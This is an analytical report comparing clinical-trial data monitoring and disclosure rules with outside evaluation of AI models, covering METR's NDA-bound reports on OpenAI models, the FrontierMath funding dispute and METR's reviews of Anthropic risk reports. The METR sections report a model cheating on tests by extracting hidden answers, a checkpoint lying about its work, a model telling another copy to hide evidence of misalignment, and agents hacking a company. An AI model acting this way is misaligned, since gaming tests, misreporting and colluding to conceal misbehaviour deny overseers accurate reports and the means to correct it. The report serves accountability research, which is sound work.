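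The register succeeded even though editors threatened only to reject a paper, the same penalty they used for the attestation. The difference was that anyone could see whether a researcher had registered a trial. Compliance with the legal duty is also visible, and outsiders such as DeVito's team can name every late sponsor from public data. The duty has fallen short because officials have hardly ever imposed the penalties they could. Visibility without a penalty still brought in results for about two-thirds of the trials, far better than the attestation could do for results that companies wanted to hide.

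The register and the law cannot replace an investigator's freedom to speak. Summary tables give the number of patients who died or fell ill in each group, but they leave out an investigator's judgement that a drug seems to be losing its effect, or a pathologist's reasons for worrying about a set of liver samples. Olivieri's warnings were judgements of this kind, and she gave the first one months before any figures would have been due under a one-year reporting deadline.

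AI evaluators could likewise register each evaluation when it begins. But they seldom need a journal to publish their work, so the threat that made medical researchers register their trials would have to come from someone else whose approval developers want, such as a regulator or a large customer.

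## Data monitoring committees: independence written into a charter

Journal rules, registers and reporting laws mostly deal with a trial's results after it has ended. While a large trial is running, its patients often depend on a data monitoring committee (DMC), a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor whether to continue. Like Betty Dong, members are not allowed to tell the public what they see, but they are better placed than she was because they agree in advance whom they will tell, and the sponsor usually cannot see the results either. Both arrangements belong in the committee's charter.

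### Why someone must look early, and why it should not be the sponsor

A trial can run for years, and a harmful drug may kill patients long before the planned end. Often the harm can't be recognized from individual cases. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of patients with coronary artery disease, some of whom will have heart attacks whatever they take. The drug's effect appears only when someone compares the patients taking it with those who aren't, and doctors in a blinded trial can't do that because they don't know which patients are in which group.

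In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed formal committees to monitor trial data, reasoning that people who run a trial may not be fully objective about signs of trouble in it. Drug companies began to use such committees more widely in the 1990s. A committee can recommend stopping a trial because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial has almost no chance of showing a benefit, as the Remune committee concluded in 1999.

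Testing the data repeatedly during a trial makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test a useless drug five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from the usual 5% to about 14%. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence of benefit early in a trial than at the end. They usually accept weaker evidence of harm, an approach that FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of the earlier guidance, endorses.

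The FDA advises the sponsor not to look at the same figures, even though it may have good reason to want them, such as deciding whether to build a factory. Investigators who hear that a drug is doing well may change which patients they recruit, and someone who knows the results can reveal them with a facial expression.

The sponsor may also need to change the trial midway. Suppose a new scanning method makes it reasonable to count mild strokes in the main outcome. A sponsor that has not seen the results can make this change honestly. If the sponsor already knows that its drug prevents mild strokes, nobody can tell afterwards whether it made the change for a scientific reason, and no statistical correction removes that doubt.

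This kind of secrecy therefore differs from a gag clause. Boots knew Dong's results while the public did not. In a properly run blinded trial, neither the company nor the public knows the results until the trial ends, and the main reason for secrecy disappears then.

### What the charter settles

A British research project called DAMOCLES drew up a model charter in 2005, and trial units still adapt it, as Queen Mary University of London did in its *DAMOCLES Charter DMC* (2022). Advarra, a company that sells services to sponsors, says in its blog post *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* that the 2006 guidance remains the final version in the United States because the 2024 draft is not yet in effect.

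In January 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, completed a broader guideline on running trials, E6(R3). The FDA (2025) issued it as final guidance that September. Under the guideline, a sponsor "may consider" setting up a data monitoring committee. American regulations require one only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

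The sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up, generally appoints the members and often the chair. DAMOCLES recommended including at least one clinician and one statistician, and having four or five members in total because one person can easily dominate a smaller group. The FDA's 2024 draft adds that the charter should contain procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, and for telling the FDA why. This is a valuable protection, because a sponsor could otherwise quietly replace a worried committee instead of gagging it.

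Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor beyond the pay they receive from it for serving. The 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors, which could profit if the trial stopped. It also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment. ICH asks only for members with "managed conflicts of interest". Under the model charter, the parties specify any payment beyond travel and accommodation, and members must not use interim results to trade shares.

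Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, company representatives can discuss recruitment, missing data and similar matters, using figures that combine all the patients. They then leave, and the committee members compare the treatment groups in a closed session.

The person who prepares those comparisons knows the results before the committee does. The FDA prefers a statistician from outside the company who takes no part in decisions about the trial's design. In 2006 the FDA accepted that a company employee could do the job if secure procedures kept the results from colleagues. It also conceded that an outside statistician under contract to the company might feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

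After each meeting, the committee writes to the sponsor. It usually recommends continuing the trial, and the letter may be a single sentence, because anything more could hint at the results. Under the model charter, the letter also omits the details of a split vote for the same reason. If the committee recommends a change, it explains why and gives the sponsor only the data needed to decide. It records the full discussion in separate minutes, which the FDA may request after the trial, so the regulator could later read a warning that the sponsor ignored.

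The monitoring committee advises the sponsor, who makes the decision. If they disagree, the model charter suggests having a further committee adjudicate, or holding a joint meeting chaired by a senior member of the trial's office or an outside expert. The monitoring committee may have to reveal confidential data at that meeting to make its case. An outside chair is preferable because the trial's office works for the people whose decision is in dispute. The 2024 draft's list of minimum contents for a charter doesn't include a procedure for disagreements.

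The committee also communicates with the FDA through the sponsor. If a committee recommends a change because of serious adverse events, the sponsor must investigate, and it must notify the FDA if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility the drug caused them. The FDA recommends, but does not require, that sponsors pass on all other safety recommendations. When the FDA wants to speak to a committee, it asks the sponsor to arrange the conversation. A sponsor that wrongly concluded that its drug did not cause the events could therefore delay a warning, and the guidance gives the committee no way to contact the FDA directly in that situation. The 2006 version mentions that recommendations may go directly to ethics boards, which can act on them, but each board usually has authority over only its own hospital.

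Members also need protection from lawsuits. Patients might sue over a decision to continue a trial, and investors over a decision to stop it. An indemnity is a promise, normally from the sponsor, to pay a member's legal costs and any damages. DAMOCLES suggested that members of committees for commercial trials might need a contract that makes their liability clear, but the FDA's list of minimum contents omits the subject. An indemnity against patients' claims would not help a member facing a claim from the sponsor, as James Kahn did, and a sponsor's indemnity is worth little if the sponsor goes bankrupt. A careful member would ask for an indemnity that covers claims by the sponsor over good-faith reports and is backed by insurance.

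The model charter suggests that monitoring committee members might be free to discuss their deliberations 12 months after publication of the trial's main results, or when the overseeing committee gives permission. But the 12 months never begin if the sponsor doesn't publish. A fixed date, such as two years after the last patient's final visit, would avoid this problem.

One of the sample clauses also requires members to destroy their papers after each meeting. This reduces the risk of leaks, but in a later dispute members would not have the kind of data that Kahn's team had kept and that allowed it to publish.

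### Secrecy with a route to someone who can act

Under a typical charter, a member must keep interim results from the public and report any serious concern in writing to a named recipient with the power to stop or change the trial. Dong's contract required only secrecy. She could report her results to Boots, but Boots had no obligation to act on them, and the trial was already over.

How useful the reporting route is depends on who receives the warning. A sponsor has good reasons to act on one, because ignoring it could lead to deaths, lawsuits and trouble with the regulator, but it also has a reason to delay if the drug is valuable. If the committee's concern is that the sponsor has misled the public, reporting it to the sponsor alone may achieve very little.

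### AstraZeneca: a correction within three days

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a mostly American trial. The analysis covered 32,449 participants and 141 cases, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Efficacy of 79% means that vaccinated people fell ill at 21% of the rate in the placebo group. Twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo, so the figure implies about 42 cases among the vaccinated and 99 in the placebo group.

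The trial's data and safety monitoring board (a term American trials often use for a DMC) had seen more recent data. Late that day it told the company and two government bodies that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. One of those bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the objection public soon after midnight. NIAID said the company's information might have given "an incomplete view of the efficacy data" but, as Gale (2021) noted, did not elaborate. WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called the statement unusual.

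The *New York Times* then obtained the board's letter, which put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). ContagionLive also wrote that the board had accused the company of deliberately misleading the public, but this is a paraphrase and may be stronger than the letter's wording.

AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a planned interim analysis and agreed to give the board its latest data, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. Within three days of the first announcement, the company published a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that September gave 74%, the top of the board's range.

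These differences are small, and a few extra cases in one group could account for them. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, still thought the vaccine was probably very good. The midnight statement may even have weakened public confidence that the vaccine deserved. But the board was right that the headline figure of 79% was out of date, and the company had a strong incentive to announce the higher number. If nobody had objected, the figure might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

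The correction came quickly because the board did not report only to AstraZeneca. The American government had helped pay for the trial and NIH had set up the board, so the board's concerns went to officials who were free to speak and did not depend on the company. The members did not have to speak publicly themselves, and no reprisals against them became known. In an ordinary commercial trial, the board would normally have sent its complaint only to the company that made the announcement.

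### LIGHT: a sponsor that published the good half

In 2011 the FDA refused to approve Orexigen's obesity drug, Contrave, without a trial to check that it did not cause heart attacks and strokes. The trial, LIGHT, enrolled about 8,900 overweight or obese patients with a raised risk of heart disease. The FDA would accept interim results, taken after a quarter of the planned number of cardiovascular events, if they ruled out a doubling of the risk. They did, and the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014. The trial was to continue, so the interim results were supposed to stay confidential.

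On 3 March 2015 Orexigen disclosed the interim results in a filing to investors about a new patent. The hazard ratio was 0.59, meaning that heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were occurring among patients on the drug at 59% of the rate in the placebo group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.90, entirely below the value of 1 that would mean no difference, so the drug appeared to protect the heart. But the estimate rested on only 94 events, and early estimates often change a great deal.

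The disclosure also threatened the rest of the trial. Patients who suspected they were on placebo might leave to take the drug, and doctors might treat them differently. On 12 May the Cleveland Clinic, whose cardiologist Steven Nissen led the trial's academic steering committee, announced that LIGHT was ending and released the results from half of the planned events. Nissen and colleagues later published the figures in *JAMA* (2016). Subtracting the first quarter from the first half gives the events in between:

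| Part of the trial | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter alone | 55 | 43 | About 1.3 |
| First half in total | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |

In the second quarter, patients on the drug did worse than those on placebo, but the numbers are again too small to prove that the drug was harmful. The 99.7% confidence interval for the first half ran from 0.57 to 1.34, which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm. It is wider than the usual 95% interval to allow for repeated looks at the data. Nissen and his colleagues concluded that the drug's effect on the heart remained uncertain because the trial had stopped too soon.

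The academics had also released interim results, which confidentiality rules are meant to prevent. But the trial was ending, so the release did it little further damage, and it corrected a misleading figure that had been public for ten weeks. One sentence in a charter could allow the committee to publish whatever readers need to interpret interim results that the sponsor has disclosed. An AI evaluator could ask for the same term, to apply whenever a developer quotes the favourable part of an unpublished report.

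### VIGOR: a board with ties to the sponsor

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding in the gut, and the trial showed this. But in November 1999 the trial's safety board learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, as Snigdha Prakash of National Public Radio reported in 2006. The two groups were almost equal in size, so if the drugs had been equally risky, chance would have produced a split this uneven less than once in a thousand trials.

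The board met again in December and let the trial continue, for some good reasons. Naproxen might have been protecting the heart, as aspirin does, in which case Vioxx could be harmless. No patients were on placebo, so the trial could not settle the question. The trial was also only a few months from its end, and stopping it would have weakened the evidence on bleeding. A board in this position can recommend measures short of stopping the trial. The FDA's 2024 draft lists several, such as having the sponsor tell patients about the new risk. VIGOR's board asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart results.

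The board's chair, the Boston rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, worked out the plan with the company. The plan counted heart problems only until 10 February 2000, a month before the cut-off for gut problems. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks in that month, and the main paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left them out. This lowered the Vioxx count from 20 to 17, compared with four on naproxen, so the early cut-off reduced the apparent danger but did not hide it.

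Weinblatt and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares, according to Prakash. Shortly before the trial ended, he also agreed to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all. Both ties conflict with the FDA's 2006 advice that committee members should generally have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor beyond their pay for serving. A Merck statistician prepared the interim comparisons, so at least one company employee knew the results while the trial was running.

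None of this proves that money influenced the board. The decision to continue was collective, and an independent board might have made it too. But the chair owned Merck shares, which made him badly placed to judge evidence that could ruin one of the company's most important drugs. He also negotiated with Merck over how to count the heart attacks.

Merck announced the VIGOR results in March 2000 and suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The drug's label did not describe the heart findings until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against placebo found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then the public had known about the imbalance for years, but not that a safety board had worried about it during the trial, or what the board's chair owned. The board had the data and could raise its concerns with Merck, but it asked for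 very little.

### How independent are these committees in practice?

In 2006 the FDA acknowledged that committees "are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", which generally selects the members, sets their task and pays them. The 2024 draft omits this acknowledgment but would still let the sponsor do all three. Critics object that a company can choose people it expects to be agreeable, and that members who hope for another appointment, or for consulting work like Weinblatt's, have a reason not to cause trouble.

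The usual defence is that the best-qualified people have nearly always worked with companies in their field, so a very strict rule against such ties would leave committees without the expertise they need. Sponsors also want committees that regulators will trust. This defence is stronger for decisions about benefit than for decisions about harm. A sponsor that hopes to sell a drug gains if regulators believe the committee's favourable judgement, but it may lose everything if the same committee recommends stopping the trial for safety.

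Surveys of practice are old and cover how common committees are more than whether they stand up to sponsors. Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008), in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, searched eight leading journals for trials published between 2000 and 2005. About 27% of the 1,772 trials they found reported using a DMC. For the DAMOCLES project, Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues (2005), in *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials*, surveyed recent practice, partly through a questionnaire sent to 45 authors who had published trials. The project's wider review found that a committee of outsiders with an independent statistician, the arrangement the FDA favours, was less common than arrangements that involved the trial's own staff. People doubted that an outside statistician would know the trial well enough to analyse it properly.

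The Danish protocols from 1994–95 are more worrying, because some sponsors could see accumulating results by taking part in the monitoring committee. Those protocols predate all the current guidance, so practice may well have improved. This would be hard to check, because sponsors seldom publish charters and outside bodies generally do not review them, a problem that *Bringing data monitoring committee charters into the sunlight* (2023) addresses. The American trial register has an optional question on whether a trial has a DMC, but a yes does not show who chose the members or whom they can share information with.

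Publishing charters would let readers judge each committee's independence. A stronger remedy is to have someone other than the sponsor appoint the members and receive their recommendations, as the government did in the AstraZeneca trial. Most AI testing has no such outside recipient. A board committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is to receive unredacted reports from outside assessors, may be able to act on a warning, but it is part of the company that built the model.

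## Testing OpenAI's models under non-disclosure agreements

By March 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider either model "audited". It had worked under NDAs, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect release. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4, though doing so might have revealed more of the model's abilities, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

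METR lists nine reports on OpenAI's models, from March 2023 to June 2026, that it wrote in partnership with the company. Its access improved a great deal over that time, but its right to publish improved much less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

### METR's notes on independence

METR attached a note on independence to its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). In the two later reports, METR begins the note by saying that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR then makes four statements in a footnote, and the support for them differs greatly.

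| What METR states | What it rests on | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | The contract | Anyone, if METR or OpenAI published the contract |
| OpenAI's review was meant to catch confidential material, not to approve conclusions | An informal understanding | Only METR and OpenAI |
| METR changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review | METR's word | Only people who saw the earlier drafts |
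| METR may freely publish whatever depended only on what is now public | Apparently the contract | Anyone, in part, because OpenAI has publicly described a similar rule |

These statements are compatible. OpenAI could have had the power to block a conclusion, told METR that it did not intend to use that power, and then left every conclusion alone. Because of OpenAI's legal right, METR itself tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public can rely on.

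METR is probably telling the truth about its conclusions. It takes no payment for the work, its reputation depends on such statements, and the people at OpenAI who handled the draft would know if this one were false. But OpenAI had to approve the whole post, including the note. If OpenAI had insisted on changing a conclusion, METR might have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers.

Repeating the note gives readers some protection, because they would have reason to ask why if a later report omitted the sentence about unchanged conclusions. Some internet companies have used the same device, regularly stating that they had received no secret government orders so that customers would notice if the statement disappeared. The device works only if a report is published, and a company with a veto can prevent publication.

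If the review was limited to confidentiality, the role of OpenAI's communications staff is harder to explain. Lawyers and engineers can identify trade secrets, but communications staff normally look after a company's image. They may, however, only have wanted to coordinate the report with the model's launch.

### What came out of the GPT-5 report

Lucas Sato of METR listed the GPT-5 redactions in an online comment. METR had removed some details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had shown OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

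The checklist matters most of the three. METR used it to ask OpenAI about things that testing alone could not reveal, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that its results were not misleading. In the Codex-Max report, METR summarised OpenAI as stating that there was no *direct* training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, which leaves open whether some other part of the training had the same effect indirectly. METR added that it had not verified OpenAI's answers and had assumed they were true.

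One entry in that summary gives readers even less information. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Codex-Max's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and adopted a ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. The summary's only support for the assumptions behind the ceiling is that OpenAI shared confidential information related to them, which METR says made it more confident. METR may well have been right, but readers had to take part of the case for a favourable conclusion on trust.

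### The terms OpenAI published

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published on the day of the Codex-Max report call the tester a "supplier" in some places and a "researcher" in others, so they probably come from more than one contract. They also differ on what an evaluator may publish once the model is on sale:

- One excerpt treats a model as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. Results from a released model are then no longer confidential on that ground, but the evaluator still needs written approval to publish them.
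- Another makes everything the evaluator produces confidential and has no exception for released models.
- A third exempts non-commercial research on the generally available version, without requiring approval.

The freedom METR says it has is closest to what the third agreement allows. An evaluator that signed the second would be much worse off, and outsiders cannot tell which agreement an evaluator signed.

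The first excerpt also counts each version and snapshot of a model separately. METR received an early checkpoint of Codex-Max (a saved state from the model's development) on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. If an early checkpoint lied about its work in 12% of trials and the released model in 3%, only the 3% figure would stop being confidential at release, because OpenAI never released the early checkpoint. Without the 12% figure, readers could not tell how serious the problem had been or judge whether OpenAI had fixed it.

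One excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order, but the evaluator must first try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A court could therefore order an evaluator to disclose a finding that OpenAI had blocked, if someone knew to ask for it. None of the excerpts allows an evaluator to warn a government agency on its own initiative, as Nancy Olivieri warned the Canadian regulator.

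The other main outlet for these findings is the system card, a document about a model's testing that OpenAI publishes with the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had the final say over what goes into system cards, though it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release.

OpenAI pays its outside assessors directly or by subsidising their use of its models, though some decline payment. Payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. METR refuses payment but accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the models. This is valuable because METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt at a task.

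A company can limit findings without a gag clause by narrowing what the evaluator examines. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's later advice on outside testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), does not address these terms. It recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, which version of the model they used, how much computing power they allowed and how they checked for cheating. These details would help readers interpret a result, but the list omits whether the developer could have blocked the report, which readers also need to know when no result appears.

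### An unfavourable report that OpenAI approved

The report on GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that OpenAI allows testers to publish unfavorable findings. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

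The cheating made the main measurement almost useless, because the estimate depended so heavily on how METR counted it:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate already beyond the tests' reliable range |

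METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI had disclosed to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

OpenAI had little to gain from blocking the cheating result, because METR could have repeated the tests on the released model and published without permission. The incidents are much better evidence of OpenAI's conduct, because they came from its internal monitoring and no outsider could have rediscovered them. OpenAI had the legal right to keep them out of the report but did not use it.

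But the report's overall verdict was favourable. METR did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the highest risk threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR even found the incidents reassuring, reasoning that a company able to detect and report them would probably detect worse ones. Approving the report caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but the company could lose a product if it approved a report that called a model too dangerous to release.

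Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that OpenAI never blocks findings and that it blocks half of the unfavourable ones at random. An unfavourable finding is twice as likely to be published if OpenAI never blocks any, so seeing one published should raise the reader's probability that OpenAI never blocks findings from one half to two thirds. But if the alternative is that OpenAI blocks only findings that threaten a release, it would have approved the GPT-5.6 Sol report in either case, and the probability should stay at one half. The report is therefore evidence against a general habit of suppression, but little evidence of what would happen to a much worse finding.

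METR warned that it may become more worried if later models show far fewer problems of this kind, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Informal understandings and written rights

METR's understanding with OpenAI resembles the assurance that a UCSF lawyer gave Betty Dong, which failed when a different lawyer had to act on it. OpenAI's staff and interests can change too, and the pressure to abandon an informal promise would be greatest when a finding was most damaging. METR might also be unable to enforce the understanding in court, because commercial contracts often state that the written text replaces any informal understanding. Even without such a clause, METR would have to prove what the two sides had meant.

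METR defends informal arrangements as a way for both sides to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. This is a serious argument, because a company that can veto a report may share more with the evaluator. As in the earlier calculation, suppose an evaluator with inside access detects 80% of problems and the developer blocks a quarter of its negative findings, so readers hear about 60% of the problems. An evaluator that tests only the public model may be free to publish everything, but if it detects only 50% of problems, readers learn less. The advantage of inside access disappears if the developer blocks 37.5% or more of negative findings, and readers cannot find out how many it blocks.

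The argument is weaker because OpenAI has shared internal information without a veto. It gave up its veto for the *Frontier Risk Report*, a change that METR called a meaningful improvement. The later GPT-5.6 Sol report drew on updated answers from the same exercise but again needed OpenAI's approval. In November 2026, OpenAI put more of its terms in writing for assessors embedded in the company.

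METR's own rules make it less likely that a blocked finding would leak. In an excerpt from its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff to base any comment about a developer only on public information. It also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer is close to being able to do a given task, except in official communications. METR needs such rules to keep developers' trust, but they also mean that a worried employee cannot mention a problem in conversation if a company blocks the official report.

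### FrontierMath: keeping the sponsor secret

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI accepted a different restriction, this one imposed by OpenAI. Epoch could publish any model's results on its new mathematics test, FrontierMath, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. The test used hard, unpublished problems so that a model could not score well by having seen the answers in training.

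According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

Before announcing the test in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI had the problems and most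 of the solutions.

That became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor who had worked with Epoch published an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had never heard of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

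Epoch AI later gave a somewhat different account, writing that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. The two accounts are compatible, because Besiroglu also said that Epoch had told some mathematicians about the funding without naming the company. The contract probably forbade naming OpenAI but allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was involved, which Epoch failed to do consistently. If so, OpenAI's clause kept the sponsor's name from the public, but Epoch was responsible for leaving many contributors without any warning.

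To judge o3's 25% score, readers in December needed to know about OpenAI's access to the problems and solutions. The secrecy hid this access, though it concealed no test result. A developer with the problems and solutions can train on them. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. A developer can also test many experimental versions on the problems and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the answers. Other developers could not do this. Neither possibility shows that o3's score was inflated, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought it was genuine, although Epoch had not yet verified it.

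Epoch's main safeguard was the set of problems with withheld solutions. Besiroglu's reply implied that this set already existed, but in January Epoch was still developing it, according to the lead mathematician. A set of 50 problems can also reveal only large distortions. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on the set will usually fall between about 13% and 37% by chance. If a model had memorised most of the other answers, a much lower score on these 50 would probably reveal it, but a modest advantage from repeated testing could easily go unnoticed.

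Epoch had good reason to keep the questions secret, and the contributors signed NDAs for that purpose. Hiding the sponsor's name did nothing to protect them. It may have served a commercial purpose, such as keeping rivals from learning what OpenAI was working on, but neither Epoch nor OpenAI has publicly stated one.

As far as is known, the disclosure mainly damaged reputations. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Meyer, and several people who replied to the contractor's post said they would trust Epoch less. By 24 January, Besiroglu had apologised on Twitter too, according to the forum user bruce in *bruce's Shortform*.

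Epoch continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems. But it promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. To keep that promise, it will have to turn down any sponsor that insists on a clause like OpenAI's. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of its first agreement with OpenAI.

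## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes a report arguing that a particular risk from its models is low and gives METR the full text along with other private material. METR then publishes a review of the argument. In its reports on OpenAI's models, METR could describe how OpenAI's review had affected METR's own text. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR also comments on what Anthropic cut from them, so readers get an outsider's opinion on whether the missing parts matter.

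By November 2026 METR had published five rounds of these reviews. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but with growing reservations about the evidence.

| Date and subject | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic removed from it | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Review before publication, under an NDA | Nothing | Risk very low |
| March 2026, sabotage | Redaction and a general veto | Details behind one minor criticism | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
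| May 2026, automated research | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing | Risk probably low, but the report far from adequate |
| November 2026, automated research | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

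### The pilot of October 2025

The first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not negligible risk. They wrote the report as practice for requirements that the company's safety policy might later impose.

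METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* came out alongside the report on 28 October 2025, after ten weeks' work. METR had drafts of the report with and without the redactions, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

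Anthropic's redactions were small, and it marked each one in place. They covered how the company filters training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the progress of its internal research. METR agreed that all of this was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive. Only the comparisons between models affected METR's judgement. They included an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public report that it had shared this estimate with METR, but readers could not see the figure and METR could not verify it.

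METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. It published the questions but could not publish the answers. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

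The follow-up question worked because Anthropic was willing to correct itself. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer. To guard against this, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers. It interviewed only one before publication, and that employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies.

### Private answers about Claude Opus 4.6

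For its next review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests would have caught a model that recognised them as tests. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a review before release would have lacked.

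METR dropped or softened some criticisms because of Anthropic's answers, and it labelled the places where it did so. For example, METR asked why the new model refused far fewer requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew its objection, but readers can't see the explanation.

The private answers did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that one of Anthropic's published experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR reported this and said it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to contain undetected errors, and Anthropic left the passage in although it had the power to remove it.

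### A survey of 16 employees

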